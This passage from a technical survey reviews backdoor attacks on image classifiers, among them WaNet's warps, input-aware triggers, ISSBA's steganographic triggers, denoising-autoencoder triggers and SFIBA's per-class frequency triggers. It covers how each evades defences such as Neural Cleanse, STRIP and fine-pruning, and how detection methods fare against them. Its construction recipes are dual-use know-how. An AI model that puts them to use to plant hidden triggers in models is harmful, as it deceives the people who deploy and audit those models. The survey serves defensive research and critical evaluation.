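| Attack success rate | 6.87% | 14.98% | 91.69% | 96.22% |

A grid of 224 by 224 control points on an image of the same size gives every pixel its own random shift, so the warp loses the smooth bending that was supposed to make it look natural. The result may still be hard to see, but it is far outside the range that Nguyen and Tran judged to be almost invisible. When the strength was reduced to 0.4 at this grid size, the attack still succeeded 80.06% of the time, so the fineness of the grid mattered more than the size of the shifts.

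The noise mode also became a problem, reducing the success rate at $k = 224$ from 96.22% to 31.72%. This is probably because $M$ is now as rough as $N$, which makes $M$ and $M + N$ much harder to tell apart. The researchers therefore left the noise mode out of their ImageNet experiments, although it had protected WaNet from Neural Cleanse on small images.

Other results on larger images are mixed. *Pick your Poison* reports a success rate of only 20% for WaNet as a data-poisoning attack on ImageNet. Tajalli and colleagues reached 97.2% on Imagenette, another set of larger photographs, but only 22.1% on CIFAR-10 when the model was a small transformer.

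WaNet is still a standard test attack. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses it to poison between 5% and 50% of the training data, producing backdoored models for study. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) searches for backdoors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and keeps WaNet's original probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The attack's success rates were between 80% and 99% on the seen parts of eight datasets, one of which contains satellite images.

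### Tests against defences

Nguyen and Tran tested their finished models against three defences. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index below its alarm threshold of 2 on all four datasets, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the index was lower than for the clean models. According to the notes to their released code, however, Neural Cleanse is unstable and its index may vary from run to run.

They attribute the result to the difference between a warp and a patch. That explanation is incomplete, because Neural Cleanse caught the models they trained without the noise mode, which used the same kind of warp. Even if no patch can reproduce the trigger, Neural Cleanse can still catch a model that has also learned a shortcut that a patch can set off.

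Fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images, could not remove the backdoor while preserving the model's normal behaviour. However many neurons it deleted, accuracy on clean images was never much higher than the attack success rate. STRIP failed because blending an incoming image with clean ones disturbed the warp, so the model's predictions varied about as much for triggered images as for clean ones.

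Nguyen and Tran also used Grad-CAM, a tool that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a model's prediction. A patch trigger shows up as a small bright spot, but the heatmaps for warped images looked like those of a clean model. They also tested spectral signatures, a defence that requires the training set, which the customer in their scenario would not have. It could not separate 1,172 warped images from 5,000 clean ones.

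Wang, Mei and colleagues later tested ABS, a 2019 defence that examines individual neurons, on CIFAR-10. It detected 11 of 20 WaNet models and raised no false alarms on 20 clean ones. Nguyen and Tran had mentioned ABS but not tested it, and the conclusion they drew from their own tests, that no existing defence could detect or remove the backdoor, was too broad.

Their own method, FeatureRE, detected 18 of the 20 with one false alarm. Instead of a patch, it searches for any small transformation $F$ of the image, which it represents with a neural network. It splits the suspect model into a first part $g$, which computes features, and a second part $h$, which turns them into a class. For each possible target label $y_t$, it solves

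$$\min_{F,\,m}\; \mathcal{L}\big(h((1-m)\odot g(x) + m\odot t),\; y_t\big).$$

The mask $m$ selects a small group of features, and $t$ holds their average values after the transformation $F$. The search looks for a group whose values can be copied into any clean image's features to produce the target label. It also requires $F$ to change the images only slightly and the selected features to take nearly the same values for all transformed images. The pixel changes may therefore differ from image to image, as they do with a warp, as long as the model represents them the same way.

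To repair a model, the defender reverses the sign of the selected features. With ten clean images per class, this repair reduced WaNet's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98.17% to 0.04%, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.05 percentage points. Wang, Mei and colleagues also trained models to evade FeatureRE. Its detection accuracy dropped to 65% on these models, but they classified only 87.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary backdoored model.

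A developer who trains on a poisoned dataset can also use the defence in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, which separates learning features from learning labels and then uses only the labels that seem credible. On a set of face photographs, it cut WaNet's success rate from 98.75% to 0% and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Neural Cleanse's repair procedure left the success rate at 95.09%.

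### What people noticed

To test whether people could see the warp, Nguyen and Tran picked 25 traffic-sign images at random and made a triggered copy of each. They mixed the copies with the originals and asked 40 people to judge whether each of the 50 images was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers. They repeated this for four earlier attacks: patches, blending, faint stripes (SIG) and artificial reflections (ReFool). Participants were told beforehand how each attack worked and what to look for.

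The fooling rate is the share of wrong answers:

| | Patch | Blending | Stripes | Reflections | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images | 8.7% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 38.6% |
| Clean images | 6.1% | 10.1% | 2.6% | 13.1% | 17.4% |
| All images | 7.4% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 7.7% | 28.0% |

WaNet was clearly the hardest to spot, but the results don't support Nguyen and Tran's conclusion that people cannot detect it. Participants recognised 61.4% of the warped images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The images they recognised most often included a round sign that was no longer quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge.

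Detecting the warp in practice would be harder than these figures suggest. An inspector with the same error rates who looked at 1,000 images, 10 of them warped, would flag about 6 of the warped images and 172 clean ones. The participants also knew what kind of change to expect, which most people who handle images would not.

*LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar test with 25 traffic signs and 40 people. It reports fooling rates of 50.4% for its own attack and 28.0% for WaNet. Its figures for WaNet and the three older attacks match the originals to the last decimal, so they were probably copied, and the match does not count as independent confirmation.

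People would probably spot more of the warped images if they saw each one beside its unwarped version. In the original test, they judged each image separately, although the set contained both versions of every sign. With both versions side by side, a person could look for edges that had moved, and a computer could subtract one from the other to reveal even a tiny shift. A defender needs the unwarped image to do this, but a deployed model normally receives only one version of each image.

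Experts might also do better, at least on objects whose exact shape they know. Traffic signs have straight edges and perfect circles, so a small distortion is easier to notice in them than in a picture of leaves or water. The 28.0% rate applies to one kind of image and to people with brief instruction, and it could be higher or lower for other images or people.

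## A different trigger for every image

WaNet changes different pixels in every image but uses the same warping field for all of them. A few months earlier, Nguyen and Tran's *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) aimed to give every image its own trigger, which would fail on all other images. Many defences check a suspected trigger by adding it to clean images, and that check would not detect such a trigger.

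### A network that draws the triggers

The attacker trains a second network, the generator $g$, together with the classifier $f$. The generator takes an image and draws a pattern for it. Another small network, which the attacker trains beforehand, supplies the mask that determines where the pattern goes. The injection function $\mathcal{B}$ then combines the image and pattern as it would for an ordinary patch.

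Nguyen and Tran call an attack input-aware if the trigger is a function of the clean image, $t = g(x)$. This condition is weak, because a generator that drew the same square for every image would meet it. They call the attack strict if it also meets two conditions for any two different images $x$ and $x'$, where $y$ is the correct label of $x$:

$$\frac{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert} > \epsilon, \qquad f\big(\mathcal{B}(x, g(x'))\big) = y.$$

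The left-hand condition, diversity, requires different images to have clearly different triggers, where $\epsilon$ is a positive constant. The right-hand condition, nonreusability, requires the model to correctly classify an image that carries a trigger made for another image.

Training enforces both. For each training image, the attacker chooses at random between leaving it clean (80% of the time), adding its own trigger and the attacker's label (10%), and adding another image's trigger while keeping the correct label (10%). The last option, the cross-trigger mode, raises the loss whenever a borrowed trigger works. For diversity, the attacker adds the term

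$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert}{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert}.$$

If two images are 20 units apart and their triggers are 4 apart, this term is 5. It falls to 2 if the triggers are 10 apart, and it becomes very large if they are nearly identical.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images classified correctly | 99.54% | 94.65% | 99.27% |
| Attack success rate | 99.54% | 99.32% | 99.84% |
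| Images with another image's trigger classified correctly | 95.25% | 88.16% | 96.80% |

A borrowed trigger lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.5 points. But even if the model chose the attacker's label for every error in the bottom row, borrowed triggers would work on fewer than 12% of images.

Nguyen and Tran then removed the cross-trigger mode, and CIFAR-10 accuracy on images with borrowed triggers was only about 10%, the score of a model that gives every image the target label. The diversity term still made the triggers differ, but any trigger worked on any image. Neural Cleanse gave this model an anomaly index of 9.43, far above its alarm threshold of 2. When they removed the diversity term instead, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. The model was then trained to give the same triggered image both its correct label and the attacker's, and training failed. Removing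 both parts produced an ordinary *BadNets* model.

The complete version got past the defenses Neural Cleanse, STRIP and fine-pruning, as well as simple attempts to erase the trigger. Smoothing the images cut accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures to 69.3% but left the attack success rate at 99.6%.

The attack has two practical drawbacks. The triggers are visible, and Nguyen and Tran themselves call them unnatural. The attacker also has to control training, not just supply poisoned images, because the generator and the classifier are trained together.

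### Hiding one string in every picture

Li, Li and colleagues designed an attack for someone who can change training images and labels but knows nothing about the model. Researchers usually call it ISSBA, for invisible sample-specific backdoor attack. Its formal definition uses two functions: $G$ turns a clean image into a poisoned one, and $T$ extracts the trigger from the result. The attack is sample-specific if

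$$T(G(x_i)) \neq T(G(x_j)) \quad \text{for all } x_i \neq x_j.$$

Blending fails this test, according to Li and colleagues, because its trigger is always the same pattern.

Their own triggers come from a network that hides text in pictures. They took its design from *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019), which was designed to hide web links in printed photographs so that a phone camera could read them. An encoder receives a picture and a message and produces a residual, a faint layer of colour changes that it adds to the picture. A decoder has to recover the message from the resulting picture alone.

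In *StegaStamp* the message has 100 bits. The encoder turns these into a grid of 50 by 50 points with three values each, enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, and processes the two together. It can therefore fit its changes to the content of the picture. With $r$ for the residual and $s$ for the string, the poisoned image is

$$G(x) = x + r(x, s).$$

The string is the same in every poisoned image, but the residual depends on the picture.

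The encoder and decoder learn together by minimising a loss with four terms. With the weights that Li and colleagues chose, it is

$$2.0\,L_{\text{residual}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{perception}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{critic}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{message}}.$$

- *Residual.* This term measures the overall size of the colour changes.
- *Perception.* A trained network estimates how different the two pictures look.
- *Critic.* A third network learns to distinguish encoded pictures from originals.
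- *Message.* This term measures how badly the decoder reads the bits.

The message term works against the other three, because a stronger residual is easier to read. A bit adds 0.11 to the message term if the decoder gives its correct value a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if the decoder is guessing. Tancik and colleagues found that training went better if they ignored the pictures' appearance until the decoder could read accurately, and only then increased the weights of the other three terms.

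Training the two networks on ImageNet pictures took Li and colleagues 7 hours and 35 minutes. Encoding a picture afterwards took 0.2 seconds.

### From the string to the target label

The attacker chooses a string, such as the name of the target label, encodes it into some of the training images and changes their labels. The victim then trains a classifier in the usual way and never sees the encoder or the decoder.

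This training can link the string to the label because the poisoned pictures, which show different things and would have different correct labels, have little else in common. The decoder can find the string whatever the picture shows, so the victim's classifier can also lower its loss by learning to detect it. To use the backdoor, the attacker encodes the same string into a new picture.

Li and colleagues describe the result as a mapping from the string to the target label, but they never test the classifier on images encoded with a different string. The classifier may have learned to recognise any image that has been through the encoder, whatever the string. WaNet's noise mode was meant to prevent a similar shortcut, in which the model responds to traces that all warps leave, but ISSBA has no equivalent.

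### Success on photographs and faces

Li and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes with 100,000 training images, and 38,000 photographs of 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity faces. The victim's network was ResNet-18, and the poisoning rate was 10%. They compared ISSBA with a *BadNets* patch and a blended trigger:

| | *BadNets* | Blending | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, ImageNet | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.5% |
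| Attack success rate, faces | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Benign accuracy, ImageNet (clean model: 85.8%) | 85.9% | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| Benign accuracy, faces (clean model: 97.3%) | 96.0% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| PSNR, ImageNet | 25.6 dB | 45.8 dB | 27.2 dB |
| PSNR, faces | 25.6 dB | 45.7 dB | 28.7 dB |

With a poisoning rate of 2%, ISSBA's success rate still exceeded 95% on both datasets. The attacker can also reuse an encoder on a different dataset: the success rate was 99.4% when an encoder trained on faces poisoned ImageNet pictures, and 99.5% when one trained on ImageNet poisoned faces. The backdoored classifiers also gave the target label to at least 99.9% of random-noise images that carried the trigger, so the backdoor does not need recognisable content.

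Other researchers have reproduced the high success rates. *BELT* reports 99.0% for ISSBA on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. ISSBA is also often used for comparison. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) chose ISSBA, *BadNets* and WaNet as three representative attacks for *SoK*, a systematic study of backdoors in models adapted from pre-trained networks. *3S-Attack* (2025), a more recent invisible attack, uses ISSBA as a baseline.

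### Six defences, and what they compare

Li and colleagues expected ISSBA to evade defences that depend on a shared trigger, and they tested six:

- *Fine-pruning.* After the removal of 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, ISSBA's success rate was still above 95% on both datasets. Blending had fallen below 10%.
- *Neural Cleanse.* ISSBA had a lower anomaly index than the other two attacks on ResNet-18, and the reconstructed patches looked meaningless.
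- *STRIP.* The model's predictions were less certain for blends of ISSBA images than for blends of the other triggered images, so STRIP had more trouble picking them out.
- *SentiNet.* The saliency maps did not reveal where the trigger was.
- *DF-TND.* This 2020 method looks for a class whose score rises unusually far under an adversarial perturbation. The target label's score did not rise the most, even after Li and colleagues had tuned the method to work as well as possible against ISSBA.
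- *Spectral signatures.* Clean images received unexpectedly high outlier scores in a test with 50 clean and 50 poisoned images.

In one exception, on faces with a different network (VGG-16), ISSBA had the highest anomaly index of the three attacks. Li and colleagues still count this as resistance because the reconstructed patch looked nothing like a trigger. But a defender does not know what the trigger looks like, so they would go by the index and suspect the ISSBA model most.

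The comparison also has a design weakness, because ISSBA's trigger both varies between images and covers the whole picture, while the *BadNets* and blended triggers do neither. Those two were the same white square of 20 by 20 pixels, in the same corner, at different strengths. Neural Cleanse searches for small patches and SentiNet for compact regions, so a trigger spread over the whole picture could evade both even if it were the same in every image.

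An extra experiment by Li and colleagues partly separates the two explanations. They adapted an attack on video models whose trigger is a single adversarial perturbation, spread over the picture and shared by all images. SentiNet's saliency maps consistently identified this trigger, so spreading it over the picture was not enough to evade SentiNet. They report no comparison of this kind for the other five defences. Later work has also weakened the claim that varying triggers escape detection. The method in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) flagged 99.6% of the ISSBA images in a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set and 88.3% of the input-aware ones.

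### Why blending gets the better score

ISSBA is meant to be invisible, but its PSNR on ImageNet is 27.2 decibels, compared with 45.8 for blending. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but still judge the blended trigger easier to see, especially on dark backgrounds.

The two claims are compatible because PSNR depends on the average squared change over the whole picture. The blended square covers less than 1% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. Its score of 45.8 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 15 steps on the 0–255 scale inside the square and no change outside it. ISSBA's 27.2 decibels correspond to a typical change of about 11 steps across all the colour values in the picture. ISSBA therefore typically changes an altered pixel less, but its average squared change is roughly 70 times as large.

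People may well notice a faint square with straight edges sooner than irregular changes that follow the picture's texture. This supports the judgement of Li and colleagues but does not confirm it, because they relied on their own impression of example images and did not ask other people. Nguyen and Tran did ask other people about WaNet. ISSBA also changes some values by much more than 11 steps. Its largest change averaged 83 steps, against 23 for the blended square.

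### Triggers that work on other pictures

Li and colleagues also tested whether a trigger works only on the image it was made for. To each test image $x$, they added the residual that the encoder had made for another image $x'$. The attack success rate was 23.3% on ImageNet and 98.1% on faces.

The face triggers differ from picture to picture, as the definition requires, but nearly any of them works on nearly any face. Even the 23.3% on ImageNet is far above the 0.5% that random guessing would give with 200 classes.

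If a residual from one face works on almost all the others, some fixed patterns act as a shared trigger, which ISSBA was supposed to avoid. Yet fine-pruning failed on the face model just as it did on the ImageNet model, so something must have protected the face model's backdoor other than each trigger working on only one picture.

Li and colleagues suggest that triggers carry over between faces because faces resemble one another. They had also aligned and cropped the photographs, so the eyes and mouths were in about the same place. ISSBA has no equivalent of the cross-trigger mode, which trained the input-aware model to ignore triggers made for other images. Nguyen and Tran's ablation had already shown that triggers can carry over between images without that mode.

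### Three meanings of "sample-specific"

These results separate three properties that the term "sample-specific" can refer to.

The weakest sense is *a different pixel change*, where the difference between the triggered picture and the original depends on the picture. Almost every attack has this property. For example, a white square, whether opaque or blended, brightens dark pixels more than light ones. The faint checkerboard of Yang and colleagues is one of the few exceptions, because it adds the same amounts to every picture.

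Li and colleagues' formal definition leaves unclear which attacks are sample-specific, because the answer depends on what $T$ extracts. If $T$ returns the pattern the attacker started from, blending is not sample-specific. But when they exchange triggers between pictures, $T$ returns the pixel change, which would make blending sample-specific too.

A stronger property would be a different rule for making the trigger in each picture, but none of the attacks described so far has it. The input-aware attack uses one generator for all pictures, and ISSBA uses one encoder and one string. A backdoor probably needs some common rule to work on pictures that the model has never seen. If every picture had an unrelated rule, the model could only memorise examples, as it did when Chen and colleagues used a single photograph as the key.

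The third property is that *each trigger works on one image only*. Triggers can change the pixels of each image differently and still lack this property, as the ISSBA results on faces show, so researchers have to test for it by moving triggers between pictures.

| Attack | Pixel change | What all images share | Result of reusing a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Same | The pattern | Works, because all triggers are identical |
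| Blending | Different | The pattern and blend ratio | The same pattern works on all images |
| WaNet | Different | The warping field | The same field works on all images |
| Input-aware | Different | The generator | Mostly fails |
| ISSBA | Different | The encoder and string | Works on 23.3% of ImageNet pictures and 98.1% of faces |

WaNet is therefore sample-specific only in the weakest sense, because Nguyen and Tran needed one warping field to work on every image. Copying the pixel changes from one warped picture to another, instead of reusing the field, would probably fail to trigger the backdoor, because the changes follow the edges of the original picture.

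Published classifications do not distinguish these properties. *BackdoorBench* (2024) lists both ISSBA and Sleeper Agent as sample-specific. But Sleeper Agent's trigger is one fixed patch, and only the attacker's changes to the training images vary from image to image.

*BELT* scores triggers on exclusivity, which measures how closely a trigger must match the original to work. The score runs from 0%, where the trigger still works after almost any distortion, to 100%, where only the exact trigger works. On CIFAR-10, *BadNets* scored 0%, blending 1%, the input-aware attack 6% and ISSBA 22%. The input-aware attack scored low even though its triggers mostly fail on other pictures, so a trigger can be specific to one picture and still work when heavily distorted.

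### Traces left by a repair network

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, aim to make invisible triggers that each work on only one picture, again by altering only training data and labels. They first damage the picture visibly, for instance by painting all its edges or corners dark red or mixing in 20% random noise. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore damaged pictures, then repairs it imperfectly, and the remaining traces are the trigger. The poisoned image is $E(I(x))$, where $x$ is the original picture, $I$ is the damage and $E$ is the repair.

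This takes less preparation than ISSBA. Training the autoencoder took under three minutes, and making a triggered picture took at most 26 milliseconds. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the success rate was at least 99.8% for all three kinds of damage, both on 200 ImageNet classes and on photographs of 155 people. At 1%, it was between 93.7% and 95.1% on ImageNet and above 99.5% on faces.

When Wang, Xue and colleagues gave each test picture the trigger from another picture chosen at random, the attack's success rate was at most 0.24% on ImageNet and 1.52% on faces. The faces came from the same collection that Li and colleagues had used, although the people, image size and network were different. These rates are far below ISSBA's 98.1%, which suggests that the similarity of faces doesn't fully explain why triggers are interchangeable, and that how the attacker makes them also matters.

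It is less clear what the model has learned. The three kinds of damage gave almost identical success rates, which would also happen if the model detected only that a picture had been through the autoencoder. An autoencoder loses some fine detail in every picture, and adding one picture's residual to another would not reproduce that loss. Passing undamaged pictures through the autoencoder would have tested this explanation, but the paper reports no such control.

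There is also some reason to doubt that the triggers are imperceptible. Their PSNR on ImageNet was between 24.5 and 25.1 decibels, barely above the 24.1 of a *BadNets* patch in the same comparison and lower than ISSBA's 27.2 in its own comparison. Wang, Xue and colleagues did not ask other people to look for the triggers.

After fine-pruning removed 30% of the neurons, the attack still had a success rate of at least 91% on ImageNet and 81% on faces. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored ImageNet models a lower anomaly index than the clean model. On faces, it flagged both the backdoored models and the clean one, so that result doesn't show whether it can detect the attack. The journal version, *IsBad* (2025), reports that the attack also evades two newer defences, BDMAE and BTI-DBF.

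### A separate trigger for every class

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SFIBA*, vary the rule as well as the pixels, but by target class instead of by picture. In most attacks the attacker fixes one target label in advance. Yin and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that lets an attacker in as an employee called Bob. If Bob leaves and the company deletes his data, the backdoor becomes useless. With SFIBA, the attacker can switch to another employee without poisoning the model again, because every class has its own trigger:

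$$f(\mathcal{B}_t(x)) = y_t \quad \text{for every class } t.$$

Each class gets a small square block of the picture and one of the three colour channels. A CIFAR-10 picture, at 32 by 32 pixels, has room for four blocks of 8 by 8 pixels with 8-pixel gaps between them. Four blocks and three channels give 12 combinations, enough for the ten classes. The gaps reduce the risk that flipping or cropping moves one class's trigger into another's block.

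To add a trigger, the attacker does the following:

1. Apply a Fourier transform to the block, which describes it as a sum of waves, and separate the waves' strengths from their positions. Leave the positions alone, because they carry most of what people recognise.
2. Add some detail from a fixed trigger picture to the strengths, scaled by a factor $K$.
3. Convert the result back to pixels and keep only the horizontal or only the vertical part of the change. Neighbouring blocks use different directions.
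4. Adjust $K$ for each picture, aiming for a PSNR between 40 and 42 decibels.

The result depends on the original block and on $K$, so the pixel changes differ between pictures with the same target label.

Yin and colleagues tested SFIBA by poisoning 3% of the training images for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 2.5% for a set of 100 ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, each of the ten backdoors used only 0.3% of the training set. The success rate, averaged over all target classes, was above 99% on all three datasets. An earlier data-only attack with several targets, One-to-N, reached about 61% on CIFAR-10 and at most 15% on the other two.

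The average PSNR was above 40 decibels on every dataset, much higher than for ISSBA or IsBad. As with the blended square, this is partly because the trigger is small. On CIFAR-10 it occupies 64 of the picture's 3,072 colour values, and the reported PSNR corresponds to a typical change of about 16 steps in each of those 64.

SFIBA evaded all five defences that Yin and colleagues tried, but the variation in its pixel changes may have contributed little. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that stands out from the others, and SFIBA gives every class a backdoor. Yin and colleagues give the same explanation for why SFIBA evaded EBBA, which looks for a class with unusually high output values.

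Yin and colleagues also offer a proof, based on a simplified model of the network, that a faint trigger stops working when the attacker moves it to a separate part of the picture. This keeps the triggers for different classes distinct. The proof does not establish whether the change made to one picture would work in the same block of another, and they report no experiment on that.

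## How hidden the invisible triggers are when measured

A trigger that people overlook can still be easy for a program to find in the image, in the features the model computes or in the behaviour of individual parts of the network.

In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the image, the feature space and the network's parameters. They used four photo datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. For the main comparison they trained ResNet-18 networks, usually at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%, which gave 76 backdoored models. The attacks include *BadNets*, blending and WaNet, but not ISSBA.

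### Measuring images, features and parameters

For colour values between 0 and 1, PSNR depends on the average squared change (MSE) as follows:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, WaNet scored 31.5 decibels and blending scored 21.0. A score 10 decibels lower means the average squared change is ten times as large, so blending's was about 11 times WaNet's.

LPIPS is meant to match human perception more closely. A network trained on ordinary photographs computes features for the original and altered images, and the score is the distance between the two sets of features. Identical images score 0. On CIFAR-10, WaNet scored 0.0043 and a *BadNets* patch 0.0044, so by this measure a slight warp and an obvious patch are almost equally visible. People in Nguyen and Tran's test found the patches far easier to spot, although that test used traffic signs instead of CIFAR-10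 images.

For the feature space, Tajalli and colleagues use the silhouette score, as activation clustering does, to see how far clean and poisoned images separate. If an image lies at an average distance $a$ from its own group and $b$ from the other group, its score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

An image with distances of 2 and 5 scores 0.6, and one with distances of 4 and 5 scores 0.2. The average over all images is close to 0 when the groups overlap. Tajalli and colleagues first reduce the features to two dimensions, so the exact scores depend partly on that step.

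In the network itself, they measure the trigger-activated change. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which responds to a particular kind of pattern. For channel $j$ with activations $a_j$, the measure is

$$\text{TAC}_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big\lVert a_j(\mathcal{B}(x)) - a_j(x)\big\rVert_2,$$

the average amount by which adding the trigger changes the channel's output. The published figure is the highest value in the last convolutional layer. A high value means that at least one channel reacts strongly to the trigger, which gives a defender something to remove.

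These were the results on Imagenette with 5% of the images poisoned:

| | Attack success rate | PSNR | LPIPS | Silhouette score | Trigger-activated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 100% | 26.0 dB | 0.015 | 0.59 | 15.3 |
| Blending | 98.9% | 20.0 dB | 0.203 | 0.02 | 6.2 |
| WaNet | 97.2% | 33.3 dB | 0.014 | 0.56 | 64.0 |
| BppAttack | 73.6% | 40.6 dB | 0.002 | 0.61 | 59.2 |
| Narcissus | 86.1% | 15.0 dB | 0.428 | 0.04 | 5.6 |
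| Grond | 60.2% | 31.6 dB | 0.048 | 0.03 | 4.2 |

BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colour levels in an image. BppAttack and WaNet change the image least, but they cause by far the largest changes inside the network. Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger, badly distorts the image but causes only small changes in the features and channels.

PSNR values from different papers can be hard to compare. *3S-Attack* reports 20.1 decibels for BppAttack on CIFAR-10, whereas Tajalli and colleagues measured 40.5, which means the average squared change was about a hundred times smaller. PSNR also depends on which image the researcher measures. Narcissus amplifies its trigger when the attacker uses the backdoor, so its PSNR was 24.2 decibels in the CIFAR-10 training images but 14.9 at that later stage.

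### No attack is well hidden everywhere

To combine different measures, Tajalli and colleagues ranked the models within each dataset and averaged the ranks. On their scale, 0 stands for the smallest traces and 1 for the largest:

| Attack | Trigger | Image | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | Patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blending | Blended picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
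| WaNet | Warp | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Fewer colour levels | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Partly masked blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Optimised pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Optimised pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Change of image style | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Patch, planted by editing a finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

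No family of attacks has small traces in all three places. Grond comes closest, but the attacker must control training and suppress channels that become too sensitive. Grond is also a clean-label attack. Its traces in the image are close in size to those of BadNets and much smaller than those of Narcissus.

Whether WaNet leaves larger traces in the network than *BadNets* depends on the measure. At a 5% poisoning rate, WaNet's trigger-activated change was higher than that of *BadNets* on all four datasets. Tajalli and colleagues also introduce TUP, a measure that compares each channel's reaction with that of the same channel in a clean model and multiplies the ratio by an estimate of the channel's influence on later layers. Averaged over the last convolutional layer, TUP was lower for WaNet on all four datasets, for example 8.9 against 18.4 on Imagenette. A warp changes edges across the whole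 picture, so even a clean model probably reacts to it more than to a small patch, which may explain the lower TUP. The two attacks have the same combined score, 0.69. WaNet's invisibility in the image did not make it better hidden in the network, but the evidence that it is worse hidden is mixed.

Measures of the feature space can also give conflicting results. Judged by silhouette score, WaNet appeared better hidden than blending on CIFAR-10 at 5%, with 0.38 against 0.47. But WaNet's poisoned images form several clusters, one for each class they came from, which lowers the score even if none of the clusters overlaps with the clean images. Tajalli and colleagues therefore also compared each cluster with the clean images of the target class. On this measure, where a higher value means more overlap, blending was better hidden, with 0.74 against WaNet's 0.64.

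Tajalli and colleagues calculated rank correlations across the 76 models, which are +1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The average was +0.66 between two measures of the image, but −0.24 between a measure of the image and one of the parameters. They interpret the negative value as a trade-off between hiding the trigger in the image and hiding it in the network, but this is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.41 to +0.07. They have stronger evidence that measures of the same place agree more than measures of different places, with correlations averaging 0.50 higher (interval 0.28 to 0.62).

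### Why a failed attack can look well hidden

If a model has not learned to respond to a trigger, adding the trigger barely changes its features or activations. The trigger then appears well hidden because there is no working backdoor to find. On Imagenette, when the poisoning rate dropped from 5% to 0.3%, BppAttack's trigger-activated change fell from 59.2 to 0.4 and its success rate fell from 73.6% to 1.0%.

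Changing the network can have the same effect. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, the success rates were:

| | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blending | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |

A measure of how far the trigger shifts the features was 1.83 for WaNet on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, but only 0.29 on ViT-Small, a transformer on which the attack mostly failed. ViT-Small was also a weaker classifier, with 80.6% accuracy without a backdoor against 94.7% for ResNet-18, so the comparison doesn't show that transformers in general resist WaNet.

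Over five training runs of the same network on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds, WaNet's success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and its traces were smaller in the two runs where the backdoor was weaker. The success rates of *BadNets*, blending and BppAttack varied by less than half a percentage point.

To check whether failed attacks explained their findings, Tajalli and colleagues removed every model with an attack success rate below 80%. BppAttack still had the smallest traces in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. The Adap-Patch and Grond results now came from only one model each, so they trained 14 more models with each attack. Adap-Patch's 15 models had silhouette scores between 0.02 and 0.20, while the lowest score among 28 models with other backdoors was 0.37. Grond still had smaller traces than the other attacks on two of the three parameter measures,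 but its trigger-activated change overlapped with theirs.

### Comparing the traces with ten defences

Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Three of these, including Neural Cleanse, reconstruct the trigger. Four, including STRIP and spectral signatures, look for suspicious images, and the other three repair the model. They then tested whether attacks with smaller traces were more likely to evade each defence, after adjusting for the dataset and for how well the attack had worked before the defence was applied.

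No single measure of an attack's stealth predicted the results of all ten defences. Traces in the image were most closely related to the results of defences that work on the input, traces in the features to those of methods that look for unusual images, and traces in the parameters to those of pruning and repair. A paper that reports only that its attack evades Neural Cleanse therefore gives little information about whether pruning would remove the backdoor.

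CLP, one of the repair methods, uses only the model's weights to estimate how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input, then deletes the most sensitive channels. According to Tajalli and colleagues, many attacks that are well hidden in the image or in the feature space still fail against CLP.

A defender cannot always measure a backdoor's trace, even when it is large. Of the measures in the study, only the one that CLP uses can be calculated without the trigger or the poisoned images. Someone who downloads a suspicious model usually has neither, unlike a researcher who planted the backdoor.

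### Looking for unnatural frequencies

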